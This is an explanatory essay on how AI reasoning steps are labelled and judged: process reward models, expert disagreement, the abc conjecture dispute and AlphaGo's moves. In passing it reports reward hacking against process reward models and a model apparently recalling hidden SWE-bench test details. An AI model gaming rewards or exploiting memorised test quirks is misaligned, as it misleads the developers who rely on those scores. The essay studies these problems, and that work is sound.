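Suppose the problem is to add the first 20 odd numbers, from 1 to 39, and a solution begins by pairing the smallest with the largest, "1 + 39 = 40". The completer continues from there five times. In three continuations, it counts ten such pairs and gets the correct answer, 400. In another it uses 20 pairs and gets 800, and in the last it miscounts the pairs as nine and gets 360. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 3/5 = 0.6. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise, so here it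 is 1.

A score of 0.6 is too low as a measure of validity, because the step is true and the two failures came from mistakes the completer made afterwards. The hard label correctly gives this step a 1. But if the solution had begun with the false step "1 + 39 = 42" and one continuation in five had corrected the error, that step would also have received a 1. Both labels give a sound step 0 if the completer can't get from it to the right answer.

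How often these errors occur depends on the number of continuations. If each one succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the completer recovers from a false step 10% of the time, that step will get a good hard label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. From a sound step in an unfamiliar method, the completer might reach the correct answer only 2% of the time, so the step would get a bad label 92% of the time with four continuations and 85% with eight. Running more continuations therefore gives good labels to a few more unfamiliar sound steps, but also to many more false ones.

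Shao and colleagues saw part of this when they compared their labels with their own hand marking of 160 steps from grade-school problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. The labels were also clearly worse when the completer had not trained on the test questions, so they concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. Developers can arrange that for a fixed set of training problems, but not for a new problem.

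A worked example in the same paper shows, apparently by accident, that a step can score well for promise and still be wrong. In a question from a Hungarian school exam, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. If d is the difference between neighbouring terms, the first six add up to 108 + 15d. The solution that Shao and colleagues present as correct has 108 + 30d, but it still reaches the right value, d = −3, presumably because the same error recurs in the sum of seven terms and cancels. Their reward model gave this step 0.85. A competing solution wrote 90 + 15d, which also contains one error, but it ended with a wrong answer, and its step scored 0.53. One pair of solutions is weak evidence, but the scores are what one would expect from a model that had learned which errors affect the answer.

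*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) still uses this definition. *SCAN* (2025) also keeps continuation-based labels, but tries to reduce their noise and the computation needed to produce them.

### How the sources of labels compare

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the different sources of labels. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model separately on human labels from PRM800K, on continuation labels, and on a larger language model's judgments of each step. In one test of the resulting process reward models, each model chose among eight solutions to each problem and scored a point if the chosen answer was right. The other test, ProcessBench, required each model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench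 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of eight (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The models rank in the opposite order when the test counts only final answers instead of checking whether they can locate errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model that wrote the solutions, which often reached right answers through flawed steps, and did so more often on harder problems. A process reward model that correctly marks such solutions down loses points in a test that counts only answers. When the researchers isolated solutions of this kind, the model trained on PRM800K located the error 38% of the time, compared with 4% for one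 trained on the published Math-Shepherd labels.

The scores in the best-of-eight column differ by at most one point, and all three models did slightly worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%), so that ranking means little by itself. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. Human experts decided where the errors in ProcessBench are, which may favour a model trained on human labels. That can't fully explain the differences, because the model trained on the language model's labels also did better than the one trained on continuation labels, and both sets of labels came from the same 860,000 solutions.

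The results depended a good deal on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, where the completer seldom fails, the model trained on continuation labels was the best of the three at finding errors, scoring 74.0 against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and rejected nearly half of the sound solutions.

Shao and colleagues had reported that their automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH. The two findings are compatible because Shao's team used four times as much data and judged by final answers.

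Judging by final answers can also change what a process reward model does. In four published models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score in a solution fell on its last step more than 40% of the time. The last step usually contains the answer, so these models seem to have largely become outcome checks.

To reduce noise in the labels, the Qwen team kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. The final seven-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger set filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the model trained on human labels. But the filter removes real differences between the two standards along with the noise. For example, it discards a solution if the judge accepts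 a sound step but the model writing the continuations can't finish the solution from there.

### Closeness to a reference derivation

A developer who already has a good solution can score other solutions by how closely they resemble it. *R4C* (2019), a benchmark for systems that answer questions about a text, compares the steps of a system's derivation with those of several reference derivations for each question and keeps the best match. If three of a derivation's four steps match the three steps of a reference, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3. *R4C* uses similarity because paying people to judge every derivation would have cost too much. Using several references helps with differences in wording and route, but a sound derivation that resembles none of them still scores badly.

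Matching steps to a reference solution also worked poorly for labelling mathematical reasoning. Shao and colleagues tried an older method that accepts a step if some step in the reference implies it, and another that accepts a step if its numerical result matches one in the reference. Each was right about 75% of the time at best, compared with 85% for labels based on a similarly sized model's continuations from the step.

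Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, use a subtler measure, which they call the Path Faithfulness Reward. It scores a partial solution by how much more probable it makes the rest of the reference derivation. For step i the reward is

r(i) = max over t of [log P(reference from t onwards | question, steps 1 to i) − log P(reference from t onwards | question, steps hidden)].

The model being trained supplies the probabilities. If the rest of the reference has a log-probability of −20 after the steps so far, and −26 when those steps are hidden, the reward is 6, meaning the steps made that text about 400 times more probable. Subtracting the log-probability with the steps hidden stops a step from earning credit just because the rest of the reference is predictable. Taking the maximum over t lets the solution join the reference at any point, so it can take more or fewer steps to get there.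 The reward for the last step is the log-probability of the right answer.

"Faithfulness" here means loyalty to the reference, not to the model's own computation.

The model writes the reference itself. Zhong and colleagues show it the question and the right answer, have it write several derivations, and keep the one that leads it to assign the right answer the highest probability. They call this a quality filter, but it doesn't test whether the steps are sound. The bad derivation in Anthropic's trigonometry example similarly began from a suggested answer.

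On a reading-comprehension benchmark, training a small model with a badly chosen reference worked worse than using none. The model answered 70.7% of questions correctly when trained with the full method and 68.4% without the Path Faithfulness Reward, but only 66.2% when Zhong and colleagues picked the reference at random from the model's attempts.

This method should penalise unfamiliar reasoning less than the formula suggests, because the reward applies only when every attempt at a question has failed. If any attempt gets the right answer, the training uses only final answers, so an unfamiliar route that succeeds is not penalised. An unfamiliar route that goes wrong at the very end will probably score below a failed attempt that stayed closer to the reference, even if most of its steps were sound. The weighting reduces this penalty a little by giving early steps less influence, so that the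 model has some room to explore.

### Language models as judges

The simplest way to replace human annotators is to give their instructions to a language model. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, has GPT-4o rate steps in terms much like PRM800K's. A step's final label depends partly on this rating and partly on whether the solution ends in the right answer. If it does, steps rated good or neutral count as correct.

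Other developers write their own criteria, usually called a rubric, and have a model apply at least some of them. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells that each step relies on. Part of the reward is for the answer and part for citing cells that exist. A separate language model estimates how likely the cited cells are to support the step, and a step that cites no cells gets 0. A further reward for parsimony is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells, 0 for eight or more, and (8 − n)/5 for n cells in between, so a step with five citations gets 0.6.

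These criteria penalize some valid steps. A step that adds up a column of ten figures relies on ten cells, so it gets no credit for parsimony. A step that only combines two earlier results has no new cells to cite, so it gets no credit for support. The model in training can avoid these penalties by splitting the addition into smaller groups and by citing the same cells again when it combines the results. It would then learn a style of working that its developers chose, which has little to do with validity. *RSAT* calls the support score "faithfulness", although the score doesn't test whether the model used the cited cells.

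When a model judges the steps, the reference standard comes from the developer's instructions and from what the judge learned in training. What it learned is hard to inspect and may not match the instructions. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step before giving a verdict, but the judge's training labels are derived from verified final answers. Its verdicts may read like an expert's opinion on whether a step is valid, even though training rewarded it for predicting how likely the step was to lead to a correct answer.

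Gadetsky and colleagues remove the explicit standard almost entirely. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution, and read off the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to each sign. Suppose a solution has three steps and the first error is in the third. The score for that hypothesis is

log p(+ after step 1) + log p(+ after step 2) + log p(− after step 3).

One method trains a process reward model to choose the hypotheses with the highest scores, without human labels or known answers. Scoring several solutions together works better than scoring them one at a time, and raised accuracy on ProcessBench by up to 15 percentage points. But it also allowed scores to become very high when every solution in a batch was marked as having its first error at the same step, wherever the errors really were, and the researchers had to correct for this.

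This method comes closest to measuring acceptability, as judged by a language model. The model learned from text that people wrote, so human habits of reasoning still shape the standard, though nobody has written those habits down as rules or can be asked to explain them.

### What developers use now

Despite this work, outcome checks dominate the training of reasoning models. Gadetsky and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most popular reinforcement learning frameworks give a single reward for the whole response, based on its outcome. A model that trains against a process reward model for long enough tends to find patterns that score well without reasoning any better, a problem researchers call reward hacking. This problem doesn't arise when process reward models only choose among finished solutions.

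Human labels did not prevent reward hacking. When Gadetsky and colleagues used process reward models as the only source of reward, the one trained on PRM800K's human labels quickly led to it. Their own reward model, trained on the same solutions without the labels, was less vulnerable but not immune. When they used it to train one small mathematics model, accuracy was 4% higher than with training on verified final answers.

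Step labels from human annotators are still used, mainly to train process reward models and as answer keys for benchmarks. The first-error convention is also built into annotation software. In Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, which follows the PRM800K approach, by default the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software marks every earlier step as correct. Those steps enter the training data as human-approved, regardless of how closely the annotator checked them.

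## When the experts are wrong or divided

A model's agreement with a reference standard is a good measure of its accuracy only if the standard is rarely wrong. Experts can share a mistake for decades, as researchers did about the hot hand and Go professionals did about positions they later re-examined with computers. When experts disagree, someone has to decide whose verdict becomes the standard.

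### How a wrong standard distorts a score

Suppose a model and an expert each give a yes-or-no verdict on a long list of proofs, and the expert's verdicts serve as the reference standard. The model is right with probability a and the expert with probability r. Their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong about a proof when the expert is wrong about it. Both are right with probability ar, and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − r). Since there are only two possible verdicts, they also agree when both are wrong, so

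measured agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the expert is right 90% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.892. A model that copies the expert's verdicts, errors included, scores 1.00.

Independent errors do less damage than that comparison suggests. Among models whose errors are independent of the expert's, the more accurate one still scores higher whenever r is above one half. Each percentage point of real improvement adds 2r − 1 points to the score, which is 0.8 of a point here. Someone who knew r could even recover the model's true accuracy:

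a = (measured agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1).

For the model that scored 0.892, this gives 0.792 / 0.8 = 0.99.

The ranking can fail when the errors are correlated. Let e be the share of proofs on which the model and the expert are both wrong. Whatever the pattern of errors,

measured agreement = a + r − 1 + 2e.

With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the formula gives these scores:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured agreement |
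|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Rarely wrong, errors independent of the expert's | 0.99 | 0.892 |
| As accurate as the expert, errors independent | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| As accurate as the expert, half its errors shared | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies the expert | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A model that shares half its errors with the expert therefore scores slightly higher than one that makes a tenth as many errors. A model can score above r, the expert's accuracy, only if more than half of its errors coincide with the expert's. A score of 0.95 against an expert who is right 90% of the time should worry people, though most would take it as a sign of excellence.

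A model's errors are likely to correlate with errors in the test labels, because models pick up the habits of the people they learn from, such as rejecting sound steps that take too long to check. A test that uses labels from similar annotators will count those rejections as correct.

### How medicine copes

Medical researchers have several ways to deal with an imperfect reference standard. If earlier work has established the standard's error rates, they can correct the score as above. They can combine several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance, or ask a panel of doctors to decide each case from the whole record. They can also use latent class analysis to estimate each test's accuracy without knowing any patient's true condition.

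That sounds impossible, but a simple version takes only a few lines. For each judge, let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If errors are independent, the agreement M between judges 1 and 2 satisfies 2M₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂. Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

s₁² = (2M₁₂ − 1)(2M₁₃ − 1) / (2M₂₃ − 1).

Suppose a model agrees with each of two doctors 89.2% of the time, while the doctors agree with each other only 82% of the time. We can then calculate the model's accuracy without knowing any of the correct diagnoses: s₁² = 0.784 × 0.784 / 0.64 = 0.9604, so s₁ is 0.98 and the model is right 99% of the time.

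However, the method relies on the two doctors making their mistakes independently. If they trained together and make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the formula gives the model's raw score, 89.2%, as its accuracy. Statisticians can allow for some dependence, but the result then depends on how much they assume. Following patients to see what happens to them is slower but often more convincing, because it adds evidence the doctors did not have.

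### Standards that turned out to be wrong

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which describes the damage they can see on an X-ray. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and researchers had often attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 a team of American computer scientists, economists and medical researchers tested that explanation. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations of knees to predict how much pain the patient reported in each knee instead of the radiologist's grade.

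The team then tested the network on patients who were not in its training data. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients', on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by about 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by about 43%, to 6.1 points. Since the network's only input was X-rays, much of what the grades left unexplained was apparently visible in the images.

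A network can sometimes work out a patient's race from an X-ray, so this one might have predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis alone. The team checked for this and found that the predictions also tracked pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race. The choice of patients mattered too. The Kellgren–Lawrence scale comes from decades-old research on white British patients. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average.

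The radiologists may have applied the scale perfectly, so the study does not show that they misread the X-rays. Reported pain is also a noisy standard. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used. But if they had trained the network to match the grades, it would probably have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out. The difference could affect treatment. In the team's simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%.

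A standard can also be impossible to meet. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles grew larger. In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the larger versions, the boat held three people. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle then has no solution for six or more pairs, in a reply he wrote with Claude and later described as a joke. The Apple researchers had counted every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

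Six pairs cannot all cross in a three-seat boat, and the proof is short. While there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first trip that leaves agents on both banks can take at most three agents across, so at least three pairs stay behind. Unless the boat then brings all the agents back, it has to return with one complete pair, which makes at least four pairs on the near bank. The boat can take only one pair over at a time, and a pair then has to bring it back. This repeats unless all the agents on the near bank leave together, and four do not fit in the boat. With five pairs, the same trips leave two pairs and then three on the near bank, and three agents do fit.

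A model that answered "this is impossible" would have been right, but Apple would have marked it wrong. Lawsen's point invalidates only part of Apple's evidence, because models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

Software benchmarks have a similar problem on a larger scale. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source programs. The model gets a description of the bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests that come from the programmers' original fix. In 2024 OpenAI found that these tests were often too specific, so correct fixes could fail them. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

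Many faults survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three that the original programmers had fixed together.

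The audited problems were ones a model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that wrote correct code but could not guess the hidden requirements would have scored about 84% at best, and the top score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had evidently seen the requirements during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's chain of thought included a parameter, apparently remembered from the software's release notes, that was needed to pass the tests but not required by the description. Like the model in the table that copies the expert, GPT-5.2 gained from knowing the standard's quirks as well as from being right. SWE-bench checks outcomes, but tests like these reward matching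 the way one programmer happened to fix the bug.

### How far experts agree

How often two experts disagree sets a minimum for how often they are wrong, even when nobody knows which of them was right. If they give different yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 10%.

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions, and the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If both judges have the same error rate p and their errors are independent, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%.

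That is probably an underestimate. The average error rate is 4.8% plus the share of proofs on which both judges are wrong, and that share is probably higher than it would be if their errors were independent, because two people can easily overlook the same subtle gap. Judges could also decline to mark proofs they found too complex or convoluted, so the figures leave out some of the hardest proofs to follow.

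Dekoninck and colleagues also report that GPT-5 judged 90.8% of proofs correctly, meaning it agreed with the human verdicts, and they call this on a par with human performance. If the human judges are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent of GPT-5's, GPT-5 was right about 95% of the time too. A perfect judge would have scored only 95% on this test, so the scores can show little difference between a model that matches the human judges and one that is better.

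Raw agreement can also flatter people, because two judges who mark at random will sometimes give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept their own proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two judges each mark a random 95% of steps as good, they will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the steps, and kappa will be about 0. The proof judges had almost the same raw agreement, but about 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, so chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was roughly 0.80.

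Agreement on individual reasoning steps can be much lower. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a process reward model for systems that search documents to answer questions. A language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the step labels. To test them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label 500 of the steps again under the same written rules. Of the 499 with usable labels, the two models agreed on 402, or 80.6%. QwQ-32B had marked 274 as good and Claude 255, so

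p_e = (274 × 255 + 225 × 244) / 499² ≈ 0.501,

and kappa is (0.806 − 0.501) / 0.499 ≈ 0.61.

That average covers very different kinds of steps. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for search queries, but only 0.12 for steps of reasoning. On those, the two models agreed on 28 of 50 labels, when chance alone would have produced about 25. With so few steps, the result is compatible with no real agreement at all. Kim and colleagues blame the subjectivity of deciding whether a piece of reasoning adds "new useful information". They also argue that the low figure matters little to their system, since most of its steps are searches and answers, and that is fair. It matters a good deal more to anyone who wants to label reasoning. (Both labellers were language models, so the figure does not show how often people would disagree. In a separate check, the researchers' own labels matched QwQ-32B's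 on 84% of steps of all kinds.)

Agreement also falls when judges have more marks to choose from. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each intended to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two annotators marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a three-point difference as nine times as serious as a one-point difference, was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues call the human marks a "reliable gold standard". That is generous, since the annotators differed on about two in five solutions even though the researchers had designed the flaws around the marking scheme. The marks are good enough to identify a poor solution,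 but not to settle whether a solution deserves a 4 or a 5.

Physicians seem to agree less than mathematicians. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, scores models' replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. When physicians judged whether replies met some of these criteria, they agreed with one another roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject. Several physicians had already accepted those particular criteria as important, so the disagreement was mainly over how to apply them.

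### Why experts disagree

Different problems can produce the same agreement score. One expert may have been careless, or the criteria may be vague. The experts may belong to rival schools of thought, or they may want different things.

Careless errors are the easiest to deal with. The coordinator of the proof corpus reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from a judge overlooking an error. Averaging works well here. If three judges each make independent errors on 5% of proofs, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err together, which happens with probability

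3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The improvement is much smaller if some errors are so well hidden that most judges miss them.

When annotators disagree because a criterion is vague, the criterion needs to be made clearer. Suppose 60% of annotators think a "useful" step has to establish a new fact, and 40% think it can also set out a plan. If labels are decided by majority vote, a large enough panel will reject nearly every planning step. The labels will be consistent, but they will only reflect whichever reading happened to be more common among the annotators. It would be better to ask the annotators what they meant. Dekoninck and colleagues first ran a trial in which four judges marked about 300 proofs, then rewrote the instructions wherever they had turned out to be ambiguous.

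Members of rival schools may read the rule the same way, work carefully and still differ, because they accept different methods. One statistician may reject an analysis because it depends on prior probabilities, while another would reject it if it left them out. A vote between them measures how many people from each school the developer hired. More votes measure that more precisely but don't show which school is right.

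When experts differ over values, there may be no fact that would settle the disagreement. Two doctors can agree on what surgery would do for a patient and still give different advice, because one cares more about a longer life and the other about avoiding a painful recovery. A compromise may be a fair way to decide what a model should recommend, but it is no more accurate than either doctor's advice, because they already agree on what the surgery would do. It is usually better to ask the patient which outcome matters more.

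Showing each expert the other's reasons would be an easy way to find out why they disagree. Someone who overlooked an error will often admit it at once, and two people who read a rule differently will usually discover that they were answering different questions. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be a difference in schools of thought or values. A developer who stores only the average of their judgments loses the evidence needed to tell these causes apart.

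### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In mathematics, experts nearly always agree eventually about whether a proof works. The best-known recent exception concerns the abc conjecture, which is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let R be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. R is usually larger than c, but in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R is only 30 and c is about R^1.43. The conjecture is that for any fixed exponent above 1, only finitely many sums have c greater than R raised to that exponent.

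In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in four papers that develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the idea. Raising numbers to the Nth power preserves multiplication, since (xy)^N = x^N y^N, but not addition. Mochizuki uses this map to join two copies of a number system, so that they share their multiplication but not their addition. The map multiplies a number's "height", the logarithm of its size, by N. The difficult part is to compare the two copies on a common scale and show that the height h has nevertheless changed by no more than some small error C. It would follow that Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1). A limit of this kind on the heights of certain curves leads to the abc conjecture.

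For years hardly anyone could say whether the argument worked. In 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto to discuss it with Mochizuki. They concluded that the reasoning behind Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, has a fundamental flaw. Roughly, they argued that the separate copies can be treated as the same object, and that the crucial inequality is then useless. Mochizuki replied that this simplification discards the distinction his proof depends on. "I think the abc conjecture is still open," Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2018). A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published the proof in 2021.

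Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects both positions. Mochizuki's proof needs to compare and average over many different versions of a certain structure. Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly establishes that there is more than one, and that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly argued that there cannot be many. If Joshi is right, the proof is incomplete and its best-known refutation is mistaken.

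Carelessness probably does not explain a disagreement that has survived face-to-face discussion and years of written replies. The two sides also seem to want the same things from a proof. They most resemble rival schools, although both would say that they follow the ordinary rules of mathematics. If one judge gave the proof 7 out of 7 and another gave it 0, neither could defend the average of 3.5.

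### A novice between two experts

Most people who want to know whether the proof is sound cannot check it themselves. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot judge a subject could choose between two experts who contradict each other. The evidence he considered includes how each expert handles objections, how many other experts take each side, and the two experts' credentials, possible biases and track records.

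Watching the debate over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture does not help a novice much, since each side accuses the other of misunderstanding, and debating well is a separate skill from being right. Credentials do not help much either, because his critic Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Mochizuki had proved important results before he announced this one. Mochizuki may be biased because he has devoted much of his career to the theory, but people who have spent years on a correct theory defend it too.

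More mathematicians seem to side with Scholze and Stix. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining believers as "a small circle of die-hards based in Kyoto and Nottingham". But Goldman pointed out that extra opinions add little if they are not independent. A hundred followers who would repeat whatever their teacher said provide no more evidence than the teacher alone. The same applies to any believers who rely on Mochizuki and any mathematicians who reject the proof only because they trust Scholze.

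Some of the evidence from before Scholze and Stix's 2018 report is better in this respect. Quanta Magazine quotes a comment by the mathematician Brian Conrad from December 2017, when no one had yet identified a definite error. Conrad wrote that only people in Mochizuki's "orbit" had vouched for the proof, and that nobody else would express confidence in it even off the record. Those doubts cannot have come from reading the report. They do not show that the proof is wrong, but they are a good reason for a novice not to rely on it.

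Track records are the most promising evidence of expertise, because a novice can sometimes check them directly. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and someone who could not follow the calculation can still look at the sky on the right day. Developers who hire experts are often novices too, and they can test candidates on questions whose answers will become known. This works less well for the tasks where they most need experts, because those tasks often have no answer that will become known.

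In mathematics, a proof checker could provide the kind of test that the eclipse provided. Mochizuki (2025) called formalising IUT in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, an important goal. By April 2026 his group was in what he called the early "skeletal" part of the first of five stages, and its code was not ready for release. Mochizuki sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate a theory he already considers correct, but he also hopes it will separate the question of the theory's correctness from "human social/political structures".

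The first stage covers the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Finishing it would show only that the corollary follows from the theorem, and Joshi's objection applies to the theorem as well. Even after a complete formal proof, people might still dispute whether the Lean definitions match those in the original papers, but that dispute would no longer affect whether the abc conjecture is true.

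Someone else may settle the abc conjecture first. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had solved several of the biggest problems in number theory with Claude's help. Spider's Web's *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* (2026) lists the abc conjecture among them. Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) reports that the accompanying release consists of 41 Lean files that state results but have placeholders where the proofs should be, so a proof checker has nothing to verify yet. If the missing proofs appear and Lean accepts them, mathematicians will know that the abc conjecture is true. They still won't know whether Corollary 3.12 is sound, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

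## Superhuman play in Go and chess

The rules of Go and chess settle who won, even when players disagree about every move, so the result can't be disputed the way Mochizuki's proof has been. The result is an outcome check, and a professional's comments on the moves are a process check. Programs are now stronger than any human at both games, so professionals' comments on their play show how well experts can judge reasoning that is better than their own.

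### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and wins by controlling more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in four of their five games in Seoul.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals rarely did this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reports that commentators were shocked at first but then called the move "beautiful" and "creative", and that Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a former European champion who was advising the AlphaGo team, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with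 the ones already on the board. The annotators of PRM800K had about 30 seconds per step, which would have been enough time to see the move's purpose, as Fan did, but not for anyone to verify that the move was good.

Google reported afterwards that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. The estimate apparently came from one of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned from records of human games to predict the next move. AlphaGo used these predictions to decide which moves to explore. At each point in its search, it tried the move with the highest value of

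Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here P is the predicted chance that a human would play the move, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move in that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average estimate so far of how well the move turns out. Move 37 had a P of 1 in 10,000, so its starting bonus was 5,000 times smaller than that of a move humans would play half the time. But the bonus for a popular move shrinks as the search keeps trying it, so the search can eventually try an unpopular move, and it returns to that move if its Q is high enough. The blog post concludes that Q must have been very high for move 37, and that AlphaGo must have learned this from games against itself.

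The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore measures how closely the move conformed to expert practice, and doesn't directly show whether the move was strong. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it. Both moves are famous because they worked. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points are empty, and humans would almost never choose most of them, for good reason. An expert who rejected every move with a 1 in 10,000 chance would nearly always be right.

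AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, since the game had more than 200 moves. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer and stronger program, would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. The two programs learned in similar ways and may share mistakes, but their agreement is still much stronger evidence than one win.

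Commentators also caught some real mistakes. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the match diary of DeepMind's chief executive, records that they thought AlphaGo's reply to Lee's move 78 was an error, and AlphaGo lost that game. In the fifth game AlphaGo played another move that looked like a mistake, but it won. Hassabis wrote that the move might have been a creative and effective new idea. Nobody could rule that out after move 37, and one win wasn't enough to show whether the move was good.

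### The early 3-3 invasion

Go players often claim a corner by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can take the corner by invading at the 3-3 point beneath it, but this gives the first player a wall of stones facing the centre, which helps in later fights. For a long time, professionals thought this was a bad trade for the invader early in the game. According to the American Go Association's journal, a year before professionals adopted the early invasion, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried it.

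AlphaGo played the early invasion in a series of online games against professionals, under the name Master. Lin (2017) reports in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that by May 2017, the Chinese professional Li Zhe had invaded on move 7 of an official game, and Ke Jie, then widely considered the best player in the world, had done so on move 6. Ke used the invasion in almost every official game during a winning streak. His wins are weak evidence for the move, since he was likely to win anyway.

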